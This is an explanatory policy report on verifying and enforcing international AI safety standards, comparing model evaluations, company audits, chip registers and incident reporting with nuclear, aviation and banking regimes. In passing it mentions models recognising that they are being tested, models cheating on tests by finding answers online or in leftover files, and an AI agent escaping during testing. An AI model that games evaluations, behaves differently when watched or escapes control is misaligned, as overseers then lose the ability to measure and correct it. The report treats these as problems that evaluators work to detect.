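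The institutes had other AI models grade the agents' behaviour, and people checked the grades. One AI judge disagreed with the people about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages both were too lenient. If a judge misses one failure in four, a clean run of *n* attempts only bounds the failure rate at about 4/*n*, instead of the 3/*n* calculated above.

In the cybersecurity tests, the agents ran into bugs in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have lowered the agents' scores. The institutes also found that raising the randomness of the models' output made one model less accurate but barely affected the other, so identical settings do not guarantee a fair comparison.

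### What the institutes have agreed

The network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to do the following:

- Define what they want to measure before they start.
- Score every model in the same way, even if getting the best from each one takes different instructions.
- Record whether the model's safeguards were on, and keep full logs.
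- Check AI judges against human ones, and publish the uncertainty in the results.
- Look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online or in files left on the test computer.

Evaluators should also keep the questions they use to refine their methods separate from those they use for the final score. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, reserving only 20% to 30% for the final score. This keeps evaluators from fooling themselves, but it leaves fewer questions to score. Of 1,000 questions, 200 to 300 would remain, and asking each once with no failures would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1% to 1.5%. NAAIMES offers no solution to models recognizing tests, but it asks evaluators to report any sign that a model knows it is being tested. It also warns that the absence of such remarks doesn't show that the model is unaware.

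The guidance leaves out most of what the biological weapons test would need, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't, and the interpretation of results. It applies to many tests of agents but leaves the problems specific to agents to other documents. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The same post describes a paper in which the Canadian institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold dangerous material, such as biological datasets. That is sensible, though other governments would have to trust some results they could not repeat.

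### From a score to a pass mark

The most direct version of the weapons test would compare two groups of novices, one with the model and one with only the internet, on a harmless laboratory task that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. If 5% of novices succeed with the internet and 10% with the model, researchers need more than 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testers are therefore likely to rely on written questions, which cost less but measure the danger less directly.

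A standard also has to specify what happens when there is little evidence. One possible rule fails a model only if testers show that it is dangerous. This gives the developer a reason to test as little as possible, because ten attempts will probably reveal nothing. The opposite rule passes a model only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below the limit. Ten clean attempts would give an upper bound of about 26% (the 3/*n* shortcut is less accurate for small numbers), and the developer would have to keep testing.

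The second rule is better for severe dangers because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the company that wants to release the model. The rule would need to specify the number of independent attempts, the effort testers must make and the access they get. Otherwise, a developer could meet the limit with thousands of easy questions. If the limit is very small, the rule may also require more testing than anyone can do. Governments would then have to accept a weaker statistical guarantee and combine it with other protections, such as monitoring users and releasing the model to a few customers first.

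### Auditing a company

A company audit can check things a model test can't, including whether the company followed its own safety policy, reported failed tests as well as successful ones, and protected its models from theft. Auditors compare documents with what staff say and what internal systems record. A company can be certified after an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard sets no limit on risk.

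A company usually pays its own auditor, who therefore has a reason to be lenient. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this for some industrial plants that had to hire pollution auditors. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. AI regulators could copy all three changes. California's planned scheme for private assessors will have the same problem of who chooses and pays them.

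Auditors also need criteria specific enough that two of them would reach the same conclusion. In June the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects, launched the Appia Foundation to write such criteria. Its 13 founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens, but not Anthropic or Meta. Appia plans two layers of public specifications. One will turn existing standards into requirements and guidance, and the other will help assessors check whether these are met.

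Appia is meant to let companies reuse each other's evidence. If a hospital buys an appointment assistant built on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would show that the model meets the relevant specifications, the software company would do the same for what it added, and the hospital could rely on both. OpenAI hopes the shared language of these specifications will also let national and international institutions trust each other's work. OpenAI also wants outside evaluators to disclose which system they tested, what tools and resources it had, how they drew out its abilities and how they checked the results.

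Reusing the first assessment of a model would save a lot of repeated work, but any error in it would pass to every customer who relied on it. A model can also behave differently once another company connects it to tools or patient records. The network of institutes still lists how to test a complete AI system, rather than just a model, as an open question.

Appia's members write its specifications in working groups, according to Nemko Digital, a founding member that is part of a testing and certification group. Certifiers know which requirements they can check in practice, but they could also profit from requirements that are easy to certify. A regulator relying on Appia's criteria would need to check that they cover the risks it cares about, especially if the criteria focus on ordinary business uses and leave out the weapons test.

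### What the nuclear agency does

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has the most developed system for checking states' compliance, and people who want "an IAEA for AI" usually mean that system. Separately, the agency publishes safety standards on subjects such as reactor design and radioactive waste. Its staff draft the standards, five expert committees review them, and member states comment. The IAEA says countries apply these standards at their own discretion. They are binding only on the agency's own operations.

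The other function, called safeguards, is to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Safeguards are legally binding. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency.

The system works like financial accounting. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, and compare the results with the state's records. They put seals on containers and leave cameras running so they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

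Inspectors also need to know how much nuclear material must be missing before it matters. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It combines this with an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
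| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The amounts and times help determine how often inspectors visit. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of unused highly enriched uranium within a month. This goal is a compromise, because a state with everything else ready could turn the metal into bomb parts in less than a month.

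The threshold is easy to measure, but experts still dispute where it should be. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, or roughly 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. Smaller quantities would help inspectors catch more possible bombs but would require more inspections and produce more false alarms, and physics can't determine how to balance these effects.

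*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes a passage showing that the agency's uranium figures have nevertheless stayed the same since its first safeguards glossary in 1980. Stable figures let inspectors plan years ahead, but an AI threshold that stayed the same for even three years would be useless.

### What inspectors missed

After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work was at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspected. The inspectors had been checking the material Iraq declared, and had little power to look for anything else. A year later, their samples from North Korea suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted in its first declaration. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003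 and tested a bomb in 2006.

These cases showed that the agency was not equipped to detect undeclared activities, according to PNNL, an American government laboratory that trains nuclear security staff. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. But states can choose whether to accept it, as Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* points out.

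Iran shows how losing access can stop inspectors from tracking nuclear material. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them. Before the attacks it had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. In November 2026 four Western governments complained that the IAEA had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). That is longer than the agency's goal of one month.

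The head of the IAEA said in June that an interim peace accord gave inspectors access, but in the quarter before November they visited only one undamaged power plant. They have never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the bombing began, and do not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

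Even so, the agency knows roughly how much material is missing and since when, because it measured the stockpile before losing access. No international body has a comparable record of frontier models or the computers that train them.

The treatment of the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers may be the most awkward precedent for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards in the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain only at selected facilities under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. If an AI agreement copied this arrangement, inspectors would have the least access in the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

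### Chips can be counted, but models can be copied

Specialised chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium. Training a frontier model takes thousands of the most advanced chips, which only a few companies make. Chips are also physical objects with serial numbers, so inspectors could keep a register of them and check it against what they find when they visit data centres.

A register could also support a rough equivalent of the significant quantity. Anthropic's proposed rules would begin to apply at 10^25 training operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the training would take about 290,000 chip-days, which is 10,000 chips for 29 days or 1,000 chips for most of a year. A site with 10,000 such chips uses more than 10 megawatts of electricity, so it would be hard to hide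 from a government looking for it. Newer chips would need less time, and a developer could divide the work among several smaller sites.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a shopping assistant. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and that the developer keep a record of how the model was trained. Inspectors would choose which chips to examine, so the sample could be random, and would test whether the snapshots matched the record. If 1% of the chips in a data centre had done hidden work and left evidence of it, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

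Chips could also help verify their own location. A chip would answer a coded message from a server at a known location, and because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time would show the farthest the chip could be from the server. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. This could detect a chip smuggled to another continent, but not one moved to a nearby building.

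Hardware checks would need tamper-resistant chips, the consent of the states where the chips are located, and a way to protect trade secrets. Millions of chips already in use lack tamper resistance. An agreement could start with new chips and large data centres, although the older chips would remain a gap for years.

The comparison with nuclear material no longer holds once training ends. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Nuclear accounting works because inspectors can find that uranium is missing from a store. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspecting the original can't show whether copies exist elsewhere.

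Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Controls on chips could therefore make it harder to train new frontier models in secret, or to run a stolen one for millions of users, but they could do little to stop a single attacker from using a copy to get help with a pathogen. To address that danger, inspectors would have to check how well developers protect model weights from theft. These inspections would not help once a developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

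The threshold would also have to fall over time, because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Counting chips can help inspectors decide where to look, but someone would still have to test the models.

### Reporting incidents

Tests and inspections are periodic, so regulators also depend on developers to tell them when something goes wrong. A reporting rule has to define an incident, name who receives the report and set a deadline. Existing rules differ on all three:

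| Rule | Events covered | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 days |
| Same | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | Same | 5 days |
| Same | A death | Same | 10 days |
| Same | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Same | 15 days |
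| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | State emergency services office | 15 days |
| Same | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The rules differ more in what they count as an incident than in their deadlines. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, while the EU code covers the theft itself. If thieves took a frontier model but had not yet used it, its developer might have to report the theft to the EU within five days but not to California.

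In the declaration signed in Paris on 9 November, governments and companies recognised the value of sharing information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and on early signs of serious harm, according to the text published by the Dutch government. They meant reports from companies to governments, between governments, and between companies. They did not define "serious" or "control".

Agreeing on a common definition is difficult partly because governments worry about different harms. Some want reports of discrimination or harm to children, while others care mainly about weapons and loss of control. They must also decide whether to count near misses and events during testing. A definition limited to injuries caused by released products would exclude the break-in at Hugging Face. But if every attempt by a model to cheat on a test counted, regulators could receive thousands of reports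 a week. Developers also have a reason to prefer a narrow definition, since a report could help someone sue them.

The nuclear industry solved a similar problem quickly after the Chernobyl disaster. When a reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing for two days, until detectors at a Swedish power station picked up the radiation. By September governments had adopted a convention that requires states to notify one another of accidents that could spread significant radiation across borders. In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced a 1-to-7 severity scale for nuclear events, which let officials describe an accident without first agreeing on its cause.

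Governments could agree on a similar scale for AI incidents and require international reports only above a certain level. Near misses could go to a separate confidential system, as in American aviation. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected their reports of mistakes since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Neither system would fully prevent developers from concealing incidents. Swedish detectors picked up radiation from Chernobyl, but a developer that contained an AI incident inside its own computers could keep it secret, so whistleblowers and audits of internal logs would have to help expose such incidents.

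The United States and China could use their narrow arrangement on AI incidents to try a common format for incident reports. A first notice within 24 hours might include only what happened, which systems the model reached and whether the danger was continuing. The developer could explain the cause and send the technical record weeks later, once it understood both.

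## How international standards are enforced across borders

In May 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, ruled that Russia had breached international air law when a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 people on board. ICAO could not fine Russia or send police to enforce the ruling, which Russia rejected and appealed to the International Court of Justice.

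Most international bodies can do little when a state refuses to cooperate. Yet most countries try to follow ICAO's standards, and small countries rewrite their banking laws to satisfy committees on which they have no seat. They do this because regulators and companies in large markets would otherwise restrict their airlines or banks. An AI standards body would probably have to rely on the same pressure, since none of the main 2026 proposals would let it punish a state directly.

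### How aviation standards bind

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on subjects from pilots' licences to accident investigation. The standards and practices are in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the agency. A new standard typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption.

The treaty, which the online law library PacLII reproduces, makes standards easy to adopt. Two-thirds of the Council, currently 24 of its 36 member states, must vote in favour. The standard then normally takes effect within three months unless a majority of all 193 members, at least 97, register their disapproval, so a government that does not respond counts as agreeing.

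A state can still opt out. If it finds a standard impracticable or wants a different rule, it must notify ICAO of the "difference", and ICAO must tell every other state. But other countries don't have to recognise a state's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences unless the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards, so a state that declares a lower standard loses its right to have other countries accept its aircraft and crews.

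An AI agreement could copy aviation's system of declared differences. A government that wanted a lower pass mark on the biological weapons test could declare one, and other governments would then be free to refuse models that had met only the lower mark. But this depends on honest declarations. ICAO's auditors found that only a little over 60% of the states they had audited had an effective system for identifying and reporting their differences from its standards.

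The Chicago Convention's own penalties are narrow. Members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling, and ICAO's Assembly must suspend the votes of a state that defaults on its duties in a dispute. The threat of losing its vote is unlikely to make a government hire more aircraft inspectors.

### How ICAO scores a country

Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited how well governments supervise aviation. Its auditors ask about a country's laws, staff, licensing and inspections, using a list that had 790 questions in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. The world average in 2025 was 69%, according to ICAO.

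The average score for the 159 states covered by ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* rose slowly, from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Individual countries can improve much faster. Nigeria's score rose from 70% in 2023 to 91% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. When auditors returned to countries they had already audited, scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, but fell in 39, by an average of 15.

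Governments find it easier to pass laws than to apply them. In 2024 they scored an average of 78% for having a suitable aviation law but only 57% for resolving known safety problems. If a body that certified countries for AI mostly read statutes, the countries it certified would show the same gap. A parliament can copy a model law on testing in a few months, but building a team able to run the biological weapons test takes longer.

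Audits are also infrequent. ICAO carried out 20 audits and related activities in 2025, postponed seven, identified 2,862 problems and closed 985, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). At that pace, reaching every member once would take almost ten years. ICAO is considering whether audit results should expire, and for AI they would have to expire within months.

It is hard to say how much safer the audits have made flying. Airlines had 2.2 accidents per million departures in 2025, down from 2.6 a year earlier, and fatal accidents fell from ten to four. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. ICAO finds that far fewer fatal accidents have occurred since 1999 than would have occurred at the lowest rate of the previous 25 years. It credits the audits, better technology and other safety measures, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

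### What a poor US rating does

ICAO publishes its scores, but national regulators attach consequences to them. The United States also runs its own checks, which the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes. Inspectors and a lawyer typically spend a week with a country's aviation authority and compare its work with ICAO's standards in eight areas. They do not inspect the airlines. A country gets a Category 1 rating if it meets the standards in all eight areas, and Category 2 otherwise.

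Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US flights but can't add any, and those that don't yet fly to the United States can't begin. They and their American partners also can't start selling seats on each other's flights under their own flight numbers. A well-run airline therefore suffers for its government's failings, which gives the airline a strong reason to lobby for better inspectors at home.

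For example, American assessors found between October 2020 and February 2021 that Mexico fell short of ICAO's minimum standards in several ways, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*. Mexico then spent more than two years in Category 2. In August 2026, during a new assessment, specialists expected another downgrade to reduce flights, slow Mexican airlines' growth and put pressure on fares, according to El Imparcial's *México podría volver a Categoría 2 ante la FAA* (2026). By October Mexico had kept Category 1 but had to resolve 21 findings before a final decision in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026).

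A good rating can also reward a country for meeting the standards. *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System* (Comoglio, 2026) describes a five-day American audit as a key step towards letting the airline Air Astana fly to the United States.

Few countries stay in the lower category. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), a list of ratings from that April, has only four of its more than 80 entries in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of six Eastern Caribbean states. But this doesn't prove that the threat works, because countries with the weakest oversight may never apply to fly to the United States, which would keep them off the list.

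Russia's case shows the limits of downgrading a country's aviation safety rating. When the United States downgraded Russia in April 2022, it had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft over the invasion of Ukraine, so the downgrade had almost no further effect. Russian airlines also have a large home market, and they kept flying hundreds of jets that foreign companies had leased to them and wanted back.

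### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. They are soft law, meaning international rules that lack treaty force but that states follow because of pressure, reputation or market access. One of the FATF's 40 recommendations is that banks must find out who their customers are.

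Officials from other countries review each country in turn. They read its laws, visit for two or three weeks, interview officials and bankers, and rate it on each recommendation. They also judge whether the system achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as convicting money launderers, because a country may have good laws that nobody applies. A country that does badly usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the task force may put it on a public "grey list" with a plan of what to fix. The most serious cases go on a blacklist, which in October 2025 consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea.

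Private banks do much of the enforcement. A bank in Frankfurt will ask customers in a grey-listed country more questions, charge them more or close their accounts. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Listed countries may have other problems that drive investors away, which the researchers tried to allow for but could not rule out completely.

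Many countries have changed their laws to follow the task force's recommendations. The share that complied rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to task force figures cited in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). Trager and colleagues add that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen as a result, because criminals don't report how much they launder. The 2022 review found that many countries still struggled to prosecute large cross-border cases.

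The main complaint about the Financial Action Task Force is that the countries it punishes have often had no vote. In June 2000 it named 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including the Bahamas, Nauru, Panama and Russia. None of them was a member. Russia joined three years later, but Nauru never did. More than 200 jurisdictions have now promised to follow the task force's recommendations, but it has about 40 members.

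Defenders reply that nine regional bodies now carry out many of the reviews and can speak at the task force's meetings. Since October 2024 the task force has also given the poorest countries more time and ordinarily does not consider listing them unless they pose a significant risk. These changes make the process fairer, but the members still decide who goes on the lists. They have also been lenient with the strongest member, the United States, which has never appeared on either list even though reviewers gave it the lowest possible mark in 2016 for transparency about who owns companies.

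### Bank capital rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has even less formal power. Central bank governors from ten leading economies set it up at the end of 1974, a few months after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks with unpaid claims. The 2008 financial crisis led the committee to add members and write a third set of rules, Basel III, which may be why Brookings dates the committee to that period.

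The committee's best-known rules concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. Under the first agreement, in 1988, a bank needed capital worth 8% of its loans and other assets, each weighted by risk. Loans to companies counted in full, and most home mortgages counted at half their value. So a bank with $100 million in company loans needed $8 million of capital, and one with the same amount in mortgages needed $4 million.

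The committee's decisions have no legal force, but national supervisors write them into their own rules and can fine a bank or restrict its business for breaking them. Market access also helped to create the first agreement. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard, which Japan and other countries faced the prospect of their banks having to meet in New York and London. Eighteen months later, the whole committee had agreed on a common rule. This precedent supports Chesterman and Hall's plan for an AI agency, which would start with a group of willing states, although their coalition might not include the largest markets.

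The average capital ratio of large banks in the committee's member countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, according to the committee's 1999 review. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, and some banks met the ratio by shifting risk into forms the rules barely counted. Banks that met the standard still collapsed in 2008. An AI developer that had to meet a pass mark would have similar reasons to raise its score without making the model safer.

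About 100 countries outside the Basel Committee have adopted at least some of its rules, though they have no vote on them. The committee admitted Brazil, China, India and other large developing economies in 2009, but most countries still have no seat. Powerful members can depart from the rules with little consequence. In 2014 the committee's reviewers judged the European Union "materially non-compliant" with Basel III, but European banks could still operate in New York. The last part of Basel III was due in January 2023, and the United States had not adopted it by the end of 2025.

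In aviation, by contrast, every country belongs to the body that sets the standards, while regulators in a few large markets do most of the enforcing. Countries could divide the work on AI standards the same way. This would give Kenya or Barbados some say in the standards that American and European regulators enforce, although an organisation of 193 states would be slower to agree than a committee of 28 jurisdictions.

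### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues, a group of 12 that included academics and two Microsoft employees, apply these models to AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would write minimum standards and certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws) rather than companies or models. It would check that each jurisdiction had adopted the standards in law and could enforce them.

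The system would work in four steps:

1. The organisation sets standards together with national regulators, companies and outside experts.
2. Each country regulates its own developers and data centres. It might require a licence to train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold Anthropic proposed in 2026, and to run a data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation audits the country and grants or refuses certification.
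4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and refuse to export chips and advanced models to them.

If a country let its developers skip the biological weapons test, it would lose its certificate. The organisation itself would not punish anyone, but the country's software companies would lose their customers in certified countries, and its data centres would be unable to buy new chips.

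Trager and colleagues chose to certify countries partly to protect secrets. An international inspector who examined every frontier laboratory could learn how to build the most advanced models and take the knowledge home. Under their plan, American officials would inspect American laboratories, and the organisation would inspect only the American system of oversight. Countries that can't afford their own inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor their companies for them. This is a sensible way to include small countries, but the most advanced developers would receive the least outside scrutiny.

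Sanctions also harm the country that imposes them, because its companies lose suppliers and customers, so each member country would prefer to leave enforcement to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then be automatic, and governments would have to organise to avoid it.

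They admit that the same rule could bring the system down. If a large market left, every remaining member would have to cut off trade with it or leave too, so one departure could lead others to leave in turn. Canada and Mexico, for example, seem unlikely to restrict AI trade with the United States to keep a certificate. A weaker version, which asks members to enforce the standards but doesn't require it, would lose less if a major country left.

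The plan would probably have to survive a challenge under trade law. Trager and colleagues argue that it could, because World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions necessary to protect life or a country's essential security. Judges would ask how important the aim is, how much the restriction contributes to it, how much trade it blocks, and whether a milder measure would achieve the same aim.

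A ban on AI from uncertified countries would be safer under trade law if a developer there could get its own model tested and sell it anyway, but that developer would then have less reason to press its government to sign up to the international standards. The United States had a similar ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against the way it applied the ban, partly because it excluded even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boats' country lacked a certificate. The United States changed its rules to admit such shipments and won the next ruling in 2001. The European Union already treats some airlines individually in the list of banned carriers it has published since 2006.

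### When the threat of exclusion works

A simple model shows which countries this kind of threat can influence. Let *C* be what it costs a country to comply with the standard, *L* what it loses if others exclude it, and *p* the chance that they find out it is cheating. A government that only weighs these costs will comply if

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a government would lose 2 units by complying with a standard and 10 by being excluded for violating it. It will comply if the chance of discovery is more than 2/10, or 20%, so inspections can miss many violations and still work. If it would lose only 1 unit by being excluded, the chance would have to exceed 200%, so even perfect inspection would not make it comply.

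| Country (illustrative) | Cost of complying | Loss from exclusion | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys its chips and models abroad | 2 | 10 | More than 20% |
| Makes its own models but imports chips | 2 | 4 | More than 50% |
| Makes both and sells little abroad | 2 | 1 | No chance is high enough |
| The same country, with cheaper compliance | 0.5 | 1 | More than 50% |

In the model, discovery always leads to exclusion. If members exclude violators they discover only half the time, the expected loss halves, and the first country in the table will comply only if the chance of discovery is above 40%. Making enforcement a condition of membership can therefore matter as much as hiring more inspectors.

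The numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of *L* for AI. The grey-list study suggests that *L* can be large in finance, where almost every economy needs foreign banks. For AI, *L* depends on how much a country relies on foreign chips and models and how much it hopes to sell abroad. The loss would be heavy for most countries and much lighter for the few that make their own chips and models.

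Those few countries are also the ones whose developers can create the greatest danger. China has its own frontier developers and is expanding its own production of advanced chips. The United States has even less to fear from exclusion, because American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips and it is hard to see who would exclude it. Market pressure could therefore work poorly on countries that train frontier models, even if it works very well on those that never will. The gentle treatment of American company secrecy and European bank capital suggests that such uneven enforcement would not be unusual.

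Another way to influence powerful countries is to make compliance cheaper, for example by accepting a country's own inspectors or sharing the cost of tests. A further way is to rely on the country's interest in its own safety. If testing protects its people, adding that benefit, *B*, changes the condition for complying to *p* × *L* + *B* > *C*. With an exclusion cost of 1 and a 50% chance of discovery, the country will comply if *B* is more than 1.5. Convincing evidence that untested models endanger the country that builds them could therefore do more to encourage compliance than a larger penalty. Scientific panels and shared incident reports are better suited than trade officials to supplying that evidence.

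### Chips and models as reward or sanction

Cutting off access to AI models can take effect faster than cutting off the supply of chips. A country that loses its chip supply keeps the chips it has, and they remain useful for years. Its developers fall behind gradually, which gives them time to find other suppliers. A company can almost immediately cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of its models. Anthropic restored one of them, Fable 5, around the start of July, SiliconANGLE reports. But nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded.

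Chips give governments more leverage, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and a rival industry takes years and enormous sums to build. However, restricting access to chips encourages other countries to find their own supply. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and China has spent heavily on making its own. In the model, each year of exclusion may reduce *L*. The threat of exclusion would stay effective for longer if governments never had to carry it out.

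Altman's offer to reward countries with access would be most convincing if the conditions were public and a country that met them could count on keeping its access. Governments do not ration access that way now. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to partners approved by the US government, and the June order cut off foreigners whether or not their countries had good safety rules.

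### How AI differs from aircraft and banks

Officials can refuse to let an aircraft land, but AI crosses borders through data cables and inside other products. Trager and colleagues propose restricting goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. This could cover a car whose engineers used a model from such a country to design the brakes, though no customs officer could tell that they had. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

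Defenders of the comparison can point to finance. Money, like AI models, moves electronically, and governments control it by making banks check their customers. Cloud companies, app stores and large business customers could have a similar duty to check where a model came from. This would probably work for commercial products, since a hospital or car maker has a lot to lose by breaking the law. It would do little to stop a person from downloading a model to get help with a pathogen.

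I think a more serious difference is what exclusion achieves when the threat fails.

If the United States keeps out a badly supervised airline, Americans are safer from its crashes even if the airline's home country never improves its supervision. If it keeps out a reckless AI developer's products, Americans could still suffer from a pathogen that someone designed with the developer's model, or from an AI agent that escaped during testing. Exclusion protects people from the worst dangers only if it changes what the excluded country does or leaves it too short of chips to train dangerous models.

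AI is also harder to inspect, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. But ICAO's auditors and the financial reviewers mostly examine governments, and they can judge whether a regulator has enough trained staff, money and legal power without inspecting every engine or account. Similar audits would be less useful for AI, because even a capable regulator can only enforce tests that work, and tests of frontier models are much less reliable than tests of engines.

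Aviation also benefited from the great powers' shared interest in safe air routes. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that those powers disagree more about AI, and that some might use an international organisation to learn their rivals' secrets. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, or founding the organisation outside the UN. A smaller group of friendly countries could also set stricter standards among themselves, but other countries would have less reason to regard those standards as legitimate.

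Finally, aviation regulators know much more about what makes an aircraft safe than anyone knows about what makes AI safe. Trager and colleagues reply that governments can agree on an institution before they agree on its standards. They cite the Chicago Convention, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in late 1944, after the United States invited them that September. The detailed annexes came later. This is a fair argument for starting early, but the delegates in Chicago already had decades of experience with aircraft, and the United States wanted an international organisation to exist.

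## Standards bodies run by the AI industry

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to found their own standards institution without waiting for governments to agree on one. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry writes and enforces rules for its members. Some self-regulatory organisations answer to a government agency, and others to nobody outside the industry.

### The planned Standards Authority

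The companies have said little on the record. On 9 September 2026 Lehane wrote that OpenAI would work with other frontier laboratories on voluntary standards, "with or without government support". According to The Straits Times, OpenAI confirmed six days later that it was developing a standards body with Anthropic and Google, and that the idea came from Hassabis. In July Hassabis had called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He wanted the industry to provide most of the funding so that the organisation could afford leading researchers and enough computing power.

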